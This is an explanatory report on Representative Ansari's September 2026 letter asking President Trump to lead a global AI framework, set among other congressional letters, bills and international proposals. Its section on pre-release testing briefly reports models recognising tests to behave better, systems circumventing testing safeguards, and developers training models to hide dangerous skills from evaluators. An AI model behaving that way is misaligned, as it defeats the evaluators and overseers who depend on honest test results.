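# Representative Ansari's September 2026 letter asking President Trump to lead on international AI rules

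## What the letter asks and why it was written

In September 2026, Democrats in the US House of Representatives circulated a letter by Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona urging President Donald Trump to "lead a coordinated international effort to establish a global framework" to guide how artificial intelligence develops. The news outlet Semafor obtained a copy, and Gold (2026), in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, reported on it early on Monday 14 September. It was then still a sign-on letter, which a member of Congress drafts and circulates so that colleagues can add their names before it is sent. Searches for a sent version, with a date and a list of signers, found nothing, so what follows describes the letter as it circulated in mid-September.

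### Frontier AI and superintelligence

The terms "frontier AI" and "superintelligence" recur in the debate around the letter. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change whenever a developer releases a better one. Superintelligence, which researchers often call artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental work.

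Politicians use the word "superintelligence" more freely. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to outlaw it, and they define it broadly. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Matching people is a much lower bar than far exceeding them. The disempowerment test concerns danger more than breadth, so a system with fairly narrow skills could meet it. A ban worded this way would cover AI that falls well short of superintelligence in the ordinary sense.

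The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI in general, so a Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence and a White House official who promotes "super intelligence" may be talking about different systems. In October, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* on a team led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

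### Ansari's record on AI

Ansari entered the House in January 2025 and represents Arizona's third district, in Phoenix. Her earlier statements on AI dealt with how people use it and what it consumes, rather than with AI escaping human control. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Ansari raised concerns there about the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran, the technology's heavy energy use and its possible effects on the climate, according to the website of Rep. Min, a California Democrat.

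On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar led 18 members, including Ansari, in calling on House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest American AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). The members wrote that recent incidents with AI models could be a "canary in the coal mine" for much more serious problems if the models kept advancing without regulation. They named hospitals and banks among the institutions at risk and warned that AI threatened to displace millions of workers. Ansari had therefore taken up the safety of the models themselves at least a month before AI dominated Congress's attention in September.

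### The request, phrase by phrase

It is worth taking Ansari's request apart, because a reader can easily put more into it than the words hold.

The signers address "your administration" and want it to lead rather than join a process run by another government or wait to see what others do. They leave the choice of forum to Trump, who could call a summit, sponsor talks at the United Nations or start with a single counterpart.

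The phrase "coordinated international effort" doesn't specify which other governments would be involved, and the obvious question is whether China would be. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), the two countries "each see the other as the problem". A framework among American allies would probably be easier to negotiate, but it would leave out the rival whose progress makes Americans most reluctant to slow down. The word "global" suggests including China, but leaves open whether Trump should start with China or bring it in last.

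"Global framework" is the vaguest phrase of all, because it could mean anything from a binding treaty with inspectors and penalties to a page of voluntary principles.

Ansari writes that the framework is "to guide the development" of AI. Many AI rules govern use, such as whether a company must label machine-made images or whether an employer may let software reject job applicants. Rules on development apply earlier and could affect how a company trains a model and which tests the model must pass before release. "Guide" is a mild word for rules that intrusive, but Ansari's sentence could describe either voluntary standards or a licensing authority that can refuse permission.

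That sentence does not specify whether the rules should cover all AI or only frontier AI, who would check that countries follow them, when Trump should act, or what the United States should do at home in the meantime. Ansari may fill some of these gaps elsewhere in the letter. Her request was one of several that members of Congress made to Trump that month. The bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) made a much more specific one on 24 September, naming testing and incident reporting as matters for the United States and China to coordinate on.

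### The warning of 8 September

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He had spent only four months at the company and gave up his equity when he left, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Coxon said he had worked as a researcher at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI over the previous three years, according to *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*, a 12 September report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Several current Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger replied, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could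 cause human extinction, possibly within the next few years.

Coxon's statement is about what developers believe, not whether they are right. There is fairly good evidence that they hold this belief. Coxon gave up money before he spoke, and colleagues who still worked for Anthropic confirmed his account under their own names. Experts disagree about the danger. Many put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to make it safe. Others think extinction would follow if anyone built superintelligence with techniques like today's. Some people in Washington were unconvinced. A senior House Democrat told Solender, on condition of anonymity, "I think he's wrong", and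 added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

An argument about competition links fear of AI to a request for international rules, and it was circulating by July. Fortune (2026) laid it out on 29 July, in reporting on a letter about slowing AI development. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the AI companies want the government to hold every company to the same rules at the same time and to verify that a slowdown is actually happening. A country that slows down alone may likewise give the advantage to another country, and Americans usually have China in mind. For that reason, some experts suggested a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. The July letter also called for international coordination in building the necessary tools.

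*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that by the middle of September leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, while Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving. The charge of self-interest has some merit, because companies that are already ahead lose least from a rule that holds everyone in place. But it does not refute the competition argument, because a cautious company would face the same difficulty whatever its motives.

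### Four days in Washington, then New York and Xi

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, but they wanted quite different things. Representative Ted Lieu of California was pushing a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a human-activated "kill switch" into AI systems. Sanders promised his bill with Casar. Senator Ruben Gallego, like Ansari an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on a safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that no other bill stood a chance before 2027. On Sunday 13 September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said that lawmakers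 needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026).

By Solender's count, the House had four working days left before the 3 November election, all in the week that began on 14 September, and a six-week recess would follow. News of Ansari's letter broke that Monday. The Republican leadership had given no sign that it considered AI pressing. As a member of the minority party, Ansari had little prospect of getting a bill to a vote in four days, but she could collect signatures while her colleagues were in the building.

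The breadth of the request probably helped with that. A supporter of Lieu's kill switch and a supporter of Casar's ban would have trouble agreeing on a bill, but both could sign a request that Trump lead an international effort. Even a member who doubted Coxon could sign it. This is an inference from the wording and the circumstances, and Ansari may have had other reasons for making the request broad.

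The letter also came shortly before two diplomatic events. World leaders were about to gather in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, was due to meet Trump in Washington in the week after PBS News's report of 17 September, with AI governance expected to be on the agenda. Trump would therefore have access to most of the governments needed for a global framework within about ten days of the letter appearing in the press.

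Trump's own views gave Ansari little encouragement. On the day of Gold's report, he was playing down the need for new guardrails, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). At the United Nations, he rejected limiting AI development, which he considers crucial to American technological superiority, according to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story. By 25 September, Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) was contrasting Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position.

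It is unclear how much Coxon's post prompted the letter. Gold's report came six days after the post, which is consistent with a quick response to the alarm in Congress. But Ansari could equally have already drafted the letter for the United Nations meeting or Xi's visit, and her signature in August shows that she was already interested in the subject.

### Ansari's position in November

On 3 November the Democrats won both the House and the Senate. The next day Ansari wrote on X that the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1" had to be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of an "out of control" industry and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The post appears in the Tom's Hardware article *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

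This is much stronger than the request in the September letter. A pause stops work that is under way, and a ban permanently rules out a whole class of systems, whereas a framework that guides development might do neither. In September Ansari was asking a Republican president to use his powers in foreign affairs, while in November she was telling her own party what to do with the majorities it had just won. Congress could write the measures she listed into American law, although Trump could veto them.

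Ansari's views may have hardened over those seven weeks. Or she may have favoured a ban all along and chosen milder words because the letter needed many signatures and was addressed to Trump. The letter may also contain firmer requests than the one Gold quoted. The evidence does not show which explanation is right, and the November post cannot be used to infer what she asked for in September.

The proposal from Sanders and Casar accommodates both positions. It was public before the letter, since the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* is dated 3 September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. By 23 September, when Roll Call published *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the plans included a new Department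 of Artificial Intelligence. The proposal contains all three of Ansari's November demands. It also instructs the United States to pursue international agreements to keep anyone in the world from developing superintelligence, a narrower and much stricter aim than the "global framework" of her letter. Her post mentions neither the bill nor other countries. An American pause without foreign partners would face the objection about China from July, and the usual answer to that objection is an international agreement of the kind she had asked Trump to seek.

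## How letters from Congress work, and the others sent that month

Ansari didn't need a committee, a vote or the Speaker's permission to write to Trump, but nobody has to answer a sign-on letter or act on it.

### From draft to reply

A sign-on letter starts in one member's office, where an aide drafts the text and the member approves it. Advocacy groups often suggest wording. Before approaching the whole chamber, many offices recruit a few colleagues as co-leads, preferably people whose committee posts or party will get other members' attention.

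The office then sends a "Dear Colleague" notice, a bulk message to other congressional offices. The Congressional Research Service, which researches policy and procedure for members, describes the practice in *"Dear Colleague" Letters: Current Practices*. Members use these notices mostly to find cosponsors for bills, but also to collect signatures for letters. Since 2008 the House has had an electronic system that lets senders tag a notice by subject and reach the aides who follow that subject. A notice for a sign-on letter usually includes the text, a closing date and the name of an aide to contact.

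Signatures come in over days or weeks. Some offices ask for changes before signing, but each change may put off those who have already signed, so letters tend to use wording that few colleagues could object to.

Signers may also no longer support a letter by the time it comes out. In the summer of 2022, 30 members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus signed a letter urging President Joe Biden to pursue direct talks with Russia over the war in Ukraine. The caucus didn't release it until late October, when the politics of the war had changed, and withdrew it the next day after some signers objected.

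Once the list of signers closes, the lead office sends the letter and normally publishes it with their names. Ansari's letter reached the press sooner because somebody shared a copy with Gold while it was still circulating. Early coverage can bring in more signers. It also brings the request to the administration's attention, even if the office never sends a final version.

A letter from 17 Democratic senators, which asked Trump to negotiate with Xi over AI, was publicized in a more typical way. Politico reported it exclusively on Wednesday 23 September, the day the senators sent it, according to Enikos. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who led the effort, issued his own news release that day, which Targeted News Service carried. The next day, the Senate Commerce Committee published *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a release about Senator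 Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat. Cantwell had signed Van Hollen's letter and had not written a second one. Signers routinely advertise a shared letter to their own voters this way, so someone who reads only the headlines can easily count it twice.

A government department passes a letter to its legislative affairs office, which logs it, finds an official who knows the subject and clears a reply. The White House has a similar office. The signers may get a detailed answer, a meeting, a paragraph thanking them for their interest, or nothing. The Indian news agency IANS covered Van Hollen's letter on 24 September in *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), but included no White House response.

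### No duty to answer

No law requires a president to answer a letter like this, let alone do what the signers ask. The executive branch takes a similar view even of requests for information. In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions guide the executive branch, advised that individual members of Congress cannot conduct oversight unless a chamber or committee has authorized them to. On this reading, agencies can choose whether to answer individual members. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, protested to Trump. The White House replied that it would do its best to answer members of either party, but it did not concede that it had to.

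One narrow exception is a 1928 statute that requires executive agencies to hand over information when any seven members of the House Oversight Committee ask for it. The courts have never settled whether members can enforce the statute, and it covers only information held by agencies, so it could not require a president to open negotiations.

Members have a better argument when the administration is using a power that Congress gave it. In August a group of senators asked the administration how it decides that a frontier model threatens national security, a question that arose from its use of export controls. They argued that officials who exercise delegated authority must keep Congress fully informed (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). Ansari could not use that argument because the president's power to negotiate with foreign governments comes from the Constitution, not Congress. She and her colleagues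 could only try to persuade him.

### What letters achieve

Political scientists have studied how federal agencies treat requests from individual members of Congress, mostly using correspondence logs obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Politicization and Responsiveness in Executive Agencies* (2019), Kenneth Lowande analysed more than 24,000 requests from legislators to 13 agencies between 2007 and 2017. Agencies gave priority to policy requests from members of the majority party, but those that presidents had politicised through their appointments favoured the president's party. These agencies also became less responsive to Congress as a whole, especially to members of the other party, even on routine help for constituents.

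*Legislators as Lobbyists* (2019), by Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You, offers better evidence on whether agencies do what legislators ask, rather than just reply. It examines a Labor Department programme that helps workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, and finds that contact from legislators improved petitioners' chances. So pressure from members can change decisions, at least when an agency is ruling on a specific case under rules that leave it some discretion.

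Most contact between members of Congress and agencies looks little like Ansari's letter. For *Who Polices the Administrative State?* (2018), Lowande collected logs from 16 agencies and used the handover from George W. Bush to Barack Obama to test whether members write more when they disagree with the people in charge. Disagreement had a negligible effect, while committee posts and narrow district interests mattered most. Ritchie studied senators' contact with the Labor Department and found that those caught between their party and their voters contacted it privately to pursue aims that would have been awkward in public. Ansari's letter, by contrast, concerned the whole world and was in the news before its list of signers was final.

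Nobody has comparable data on the White House, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's immediate staff. A letter to the president probably has less effect than one to an agency, which has career officials whose job includes answering Congress and depends on congressional committees for its annual budget. The typical request also asks little of an agency, whereas Ansari wanted Trump to reverse a position he was defending in public. Lowande's results on politicised agencies are probably the most relevant, since no part of the government is more political than the president's own office. They give little reason for optimism about a letter from Democrats, who in September were the minority in the House and the party opposed to the president.

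It would be hard to tell whether a letter had worked. Van Hollen and his colleagues opened theirs by citing press reports that the administration already planned to discuss AI with Xi. If Trump then raised the subject, he might have done so even if no senator had written to him.

Still, a letter can be useful to a president who is already inclined to act. The senators told Trump that they supported talks with China and wanted them at the highest level. A president who reaches a deal with a rival country normally expects the opposing party to call him weak, and the 17 senators had now made it harder for themselves to do so. Nextgov's *Dem senators take umbrage with new China tech trade* (2025) reports that lawmakers wrote to denounce "quick handshake 'deals'" after Trump agreed a trade truce with Xi that year.

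Letters also let members find out who agrees with them, and several people who signed a letter in September joined later efforts together. Democrats also kept writing. On 6 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two senators wanted to know how much influence industry had over the unreleased AI rules the administration was preparing under an executive order.

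### Four other letters

At least four other group letters on AI went out within ten days of the first report on Ansari's. The table compares them, ordered by date.

| Letter | Addressee | Signers by party | Foreign partner named | Requests | Form of agreement sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, circulating on 14 September | Trump | Democrats; no final list | None in the sentence that Gold quoted | Lead an international effort to guide AI development | A "global framework", legal status unspecified |
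| Trahan and Beyer, 16 September | House leaders | 7 Democrats, 3 Republicans | None in the passages that Trahan's office quoted | Move bills on AI oversight, security and transparency | None; the signers want US legislation |
| Meeks, Bera and Jacobs, 18 September | Secretary of State Rubio and Treasury Secretary Bessent | 29 Democrats, including Ansari | China | Shared standards and red lines; a crisis channel; action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties; talks between researchers | A sustained dialogue that aims at shared standards |
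| Van Hollen, with Cantwell and 15 others, 23 September | Trump | 17 Democrats | China | Standards for development and testing; monitoring; human control of autonomous systems; verification; a possible mutual pause | A "formal agreement" between the two countries |
| Problem Solvers Caucus, 24 September | Trump | One co-chair from each party, with the caucus's AI working group | China | Lead work on international standards; coordinate with China on testing and incident reporting; set consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks | Standards and coordination |

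The letter most easily confused with Ansari's is the one Representatives Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs sent on Friday 18 September. All three were ranking members, the senior Democrats on a committee or subcommittee, which for Meeks was the Foreign Affairs Committee. Ansari was one of the 26 colleagues who joined them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). They wrote to Marco Rubio and Scott Bessent, whose departments have the staff to prepare talks and answer mail, so the research on agencies is a better guide to this letter than to one sent to the president. The letter is also more practical than a general appeal for rules. The signers wrote that the two countries with the most capable AI had "no reliable means to inform one another" of risks. They asked for a standing channel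 for emergencies and for red lines, meaning capabilities or uses of AI that both sides would agree not to build or allow.

Ansari's signature shows that within four days of the news about her own letter she was willing to start with China and with specific measures, though it doesn't mean her letter contained them.

Van Hollen's group went furthest, asking Trump to consider a mutual pause in the development of advanced AI as well as shared rules. The senators also wanted technical means of checking that each side kept its word. They compared the task to the nuclear arms agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union had managed to verify despite their hostility, IANS reported. They wanted people to keep meaningful control over the use of AI in weapons. They also told Trump that American safeguards should not wait for an agreement, which addresses a common worry that diplomacy gives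 everyone at home a reason to delay.

The senators wrote that cooperation with many countries would be necessary, but that "it must start with serious engagement by your administration and China". In the passages that the Senate Commerce Committee published, they predicted that whatever guardrails the two countries developed would become the standard worldwide. A deal between two governments could plausibly lead to a global framework in this way, though other countries might not want to adopt rules they had no part in writing.

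The request closest to Ansari's came from the Problem Solvers Caucus, a bipartisan group led by the Democrat Tom Suozzi of New York and the Republican Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The caucus urged the administration to lead international efforts to set clear standards for the safe development of advanced AI, which it presented as a way to strengthen American technological leadership. It also demanded consequences for anyone who uses AI to attack American infrastructure. Ansari's idea therefore had some appeal beyond her party when it was framed in terms of national strength. But the caucus published its letter on the day Trump was meeting Xi, too late to influence the preparations much.

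Representatives Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, led a letter to House leaders, who could act without any foreign government's cooperation. Its ten signers called recent incidents "warning shots" and pressed the leaders to move bills that were ready or nearly ready, including dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Five of the seven Democrats who signed it also signed the Meeks letter two days later, so they evidently saw domestic law and diplomacy as compatible. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

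Republicans had written to the administration about AI before September. On 13 May, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana urged five senior officials to take a focused approach to the security risks of advanced AI and to competition with China. His letter, included in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), opens by commending the officials for their work. A member of the president's party can raise the same dangers while supporting the administration, and such a letter probably gets a friendlier reading than a demand from the opposition.

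Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer also wrote that month, pressing Trump to restrict China's access to advanced American chips and chipmaking equipment rather than asking for cooperation. A president could impose those restrictions while negotiating over safety, and they might even give him leverage, but they could also make Xi less willing to talk.

### What a majority can do

Democrats won on 3 November, but Republicans control both chambers and Mike Johnson remains Speaker until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then be able to use powers that they lacked in September and that signatures on a letter could not give them.

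One of these is control of hearings, because a committee's chair decides which subjects it takes up and when. House rules let the minority call its own witnesses for at least a day once the majority has scheduled a hearing, but the minority can't schedule one itself. That is why the 18 members in August had to ask Johnson for public hearings with the heads of AI companies. From January, Democrats can hold those hearings without his agreement. Some of the members who wrote the September letters may well run them, since a ranking member usually becomes chair when the party wins control. That would give Meeks the Foreign Affairs Committee and Cantwell the Commerce Committee. Meeks could then question Rubio in public about the dialogue Meeks requested in his own letter.

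Committees can also issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents. A subpoena would probably be most effective against the companies, because their executives cannot invoke executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications confidential. It would be much weaker against the administration. The House can hold an official in contempt for refusing to comply, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and a civil case can take years. Presidents are especially reluctant to release diplomatic papers. In 1796 George Washington refused the House's request for the instructions he had given John Jay for negotiating a treaty with Britain.

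A majority can pass bills as well. House leaders choose most of what reaches the floor, but 218 members can bring a bill to a vote against the leaders' wishes by signing a discharge petition, which has legal force. In November 2025 a petition by the Republican Thomas Massie and the Democrat Ro Khanna led to a law releasing government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. But a bill must normally spend 30 legislative days in committee before members can use a petition, and the House had four working days left before the election when Ansari's letter appeared. In January the Democratic leadership will not need a petition for bills it supports.

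Democrats would need more than majorities in the House and Senate to make law. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding Trump's veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats could improve their odds by attaching AI provisions to a bill that Trump wants, such as the annual defence bill, because he could not veto the provisions without vetoing the rest.

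Congress can also attach conditions to money, as it has done for scientific relations with China. Since 2011, spending laws have restricted NASA's dealings with the Chinese government, and at first they barred similar work by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials from that office met Chinese counterparts anyway. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that spending about $3,500 on the meetings broke the law, while the Justice Department maintained that Congress could not use the ban to stop the president's diplomacy. The dispute suggests that even a plain prohibition is hard to enforce when a president thinks the decision is his. Making an unwilling president negotiate would be harder still. Congress could pay for a negotiating team or withhold money until the administration reported on its progress, but it could not make Trump accept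 a deal.

### The superintelligence bill and the AI caucus

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* shows how much more a bill can specify than a letter. Under the proposal from Sanders and Casar, AI companies would have to submit their plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting development and get its final approval before releasing a system to the public. The ban would also cover systems with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. The ban's scope would depend heavily on how regulators measured deception, since a model might deceive someone in a test without being especially capable.

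The bill calls for international agreements, and the new department would have to work with the State Department on them. This would be an instruction to Trump's officials, whereas Ansari had asked him to lead. But the Supreme Court has treated negotiation as the president's business since at least *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), so Congress could tell diplomats to seek agreements but might not be able to control what they offered or accepted. Casar and Sanders would impose a mandatory American pause even without an international agreement, though Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to this.

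The proposal looks unlikely to pass even with Democratic majorities. It did not yet have a bill number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and any bill that has not become law by 3 January lapses, so they would have to introduce it again. Not every group that campaigns for AI safety supports it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

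A narrower bill by Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte probably has a better chance. Under their FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, developers of the most powerful systems would have to let independent reviewers check their safety, disclose what risks the systems pose and tell the government when a dangerous incident happens. The bill would give American officials information they would need if they ever promised to share warnings about AI incidents with another country, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

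Both approaches have supporters in the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on 19 November. Its co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The 29 founding members, who include Ansari and Casar, are 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considered the Republican presence notable because the White House firmly opposes regulating AI.

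A caucus of this kind is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. Its members plan to draft and endorse legislation, arrange briefings for Congress when something goes wrong with an AI system, and help colleagues who don't sit on the relevant committees take part in making policy. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) lists no international aim. Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one. Ansari and Casar could agree, since neither wants to ban all AI, but they do want to ban superintelligence. The caucus intends to endorse existing bills only if they are bipartisan. The FRONTIER Act is bipartisan, and both of its authors are founding members of the caucus, but the Sanders and Casar bill would need a Republican sponsor first.

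## What global AI rules could contain and how they could be checked

Ansari did not specify what her "global framework" would contain, but AI companies and other governments made more detailed proposals in June, September and November 2026. Their recurring elements are shared standards, testing before release, limits on dangerous capabilities, incident reporting, verification and an institution to run the system. None of the proposals is legally binding. Governments could sign two of them, and the United States signed neither.

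### The proposals of June, September and November

The June proposal came from the companies. On 17 June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had lunch with Trump and other leaders at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models, the chip trade, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and to leave China out. The lunch was closed to the press, and this account of Amodei's remarks comes from an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC, as cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition* (2026). Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said of AI, "We have to be very careful with it", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*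 (2026).

Access to American models was the incentive. Days earlier, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters after the lunch that common standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models. In July, Altman wrote in the *Financial Times* that the forum would offer the technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

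Most of the governments behind the September proposal have no frontier developer of their own. The office of Finland's president published the text on 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with signers from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that a 21st country had joined by the next day, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. The signers want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". Only a government can make testing mandatory, but none of the signers promised to pass a law.

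President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers for the third proposal, the Paris declaration of 9 November. Companies signed this one alongside governments. The list of signers changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and omits the company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also list verification among urgent matters, but the Canadian text does not. Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

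| Proposal | Backers | United States | China | What is mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, G7 lunch | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Trump attended; there was no text to sign | Outside the proposed coalition | Nothing yet; members would follow rules in return for access |
| September call | 21 countries and the European Commission by 22 September | Did not sign | Did not sign | Nothing yet; signers want mandatory testing |
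| November declaration | Nine countries and nine companies on the Dutch list | Treasury Secretary Bessent took part but the US did not sign | Did not sign | Nothing in law; developers promise disclosure and shutdown mechanisms |

### Shared standards

Governments and companies build a shared standard by contributing the methods they already use, such as test questions, definitions of dangerous abilities and rules on how much access testers get. A technical body reconciles these into one procedure so that results from different laboratories are comparable. The Paris signers agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a common format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and benchmarks. Countries without a testing institute would probably gain most from this.

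Publishing the tests also weakens them. Public questions tend to end up in training data, and a developer who knew exactly how testers checked for skill with pathogens, for example, could train a model to fail those questions without losing the skill. So testers would have to keep their best questions secret, which would make the testing less open.

Standards bodies also usually take years to agree on a standard, while AI companies release new models every few months. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work with several of these bodies, including the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

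The larger problem is getting anyone to comply. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that an AI standard is "only a suggestion" without enforcement comparable to that in finance, where international standards come with penalties. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write rules against money laundering, and a country that ignores them risks being blacklisted, which hurts it in financial markets. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold.

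Countries that broke the rules of Altman's forum could lose access to American models. This penalty would matter a great deal to a country that depends on those models but very little to China. It might also push other countries towards Chinese models that anyone can download. The US government controls access to the American models, and it had just shown its allies that it could cut them off for reasons of its own.

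### Testing before release

In pre-release testing, a developer gives evaluators access to a model before the public can use it. Besides a chat window, they need a version without the usual refusals, because a clever user or someone who steals the model may get past those, and enough time and computing power to draw out the model's full abilities. Evaluators then check whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it tries to evade human control. They report their findings to the developer, a government or both.

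Somebody then has to decide what happens to a model that does badly, but the three proposals include little about this. The September signers want independent evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks", but they don't propose giving anyone the power to block a release. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. The declaration contains no shared risk limits. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as too weak.

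Testing can also go wrong even when everyone cooperates. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, and the September signers noted that capable systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if they don't find one, they may simply not have looked hard enough.

A test just before release also comes too late to cover a company's internal use of a model, which can last for months and include building the next one. The Paris declaration partly addresses this with developers' promise to have ways of shutting models down during training and internal use as well. But developers can only shut down copies they control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards. The signers acknowledged that risk and said they wanted to preserve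 the benefits of open models, but they didn't explain how to limit the risk while keeping the benefits.

### Red lines

Scientists and former politicians called for red lines in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, a year before Meeks and his colleagues did. The signers, who included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wanted governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. According to Semafor, they insisted on "clear and verifiable red lines". Semafor's reporter thought it unlikely that the United States and China would slow down to enact them.

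Requiring rules to be "clear and verifiable" excludes many proposals. Governments could easily agree that no AI system should launch nuclear weapons on its own authority, but they would not let foreigners inspect their command systems to check compliance. A ban on models that can copy themselves to other computers without permission would be easier to verify. The parties would still have to agree on how often a model must succeed, with what tools and against what defences, to fall under the ban. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts could be banned or allowed, depending on the definition.

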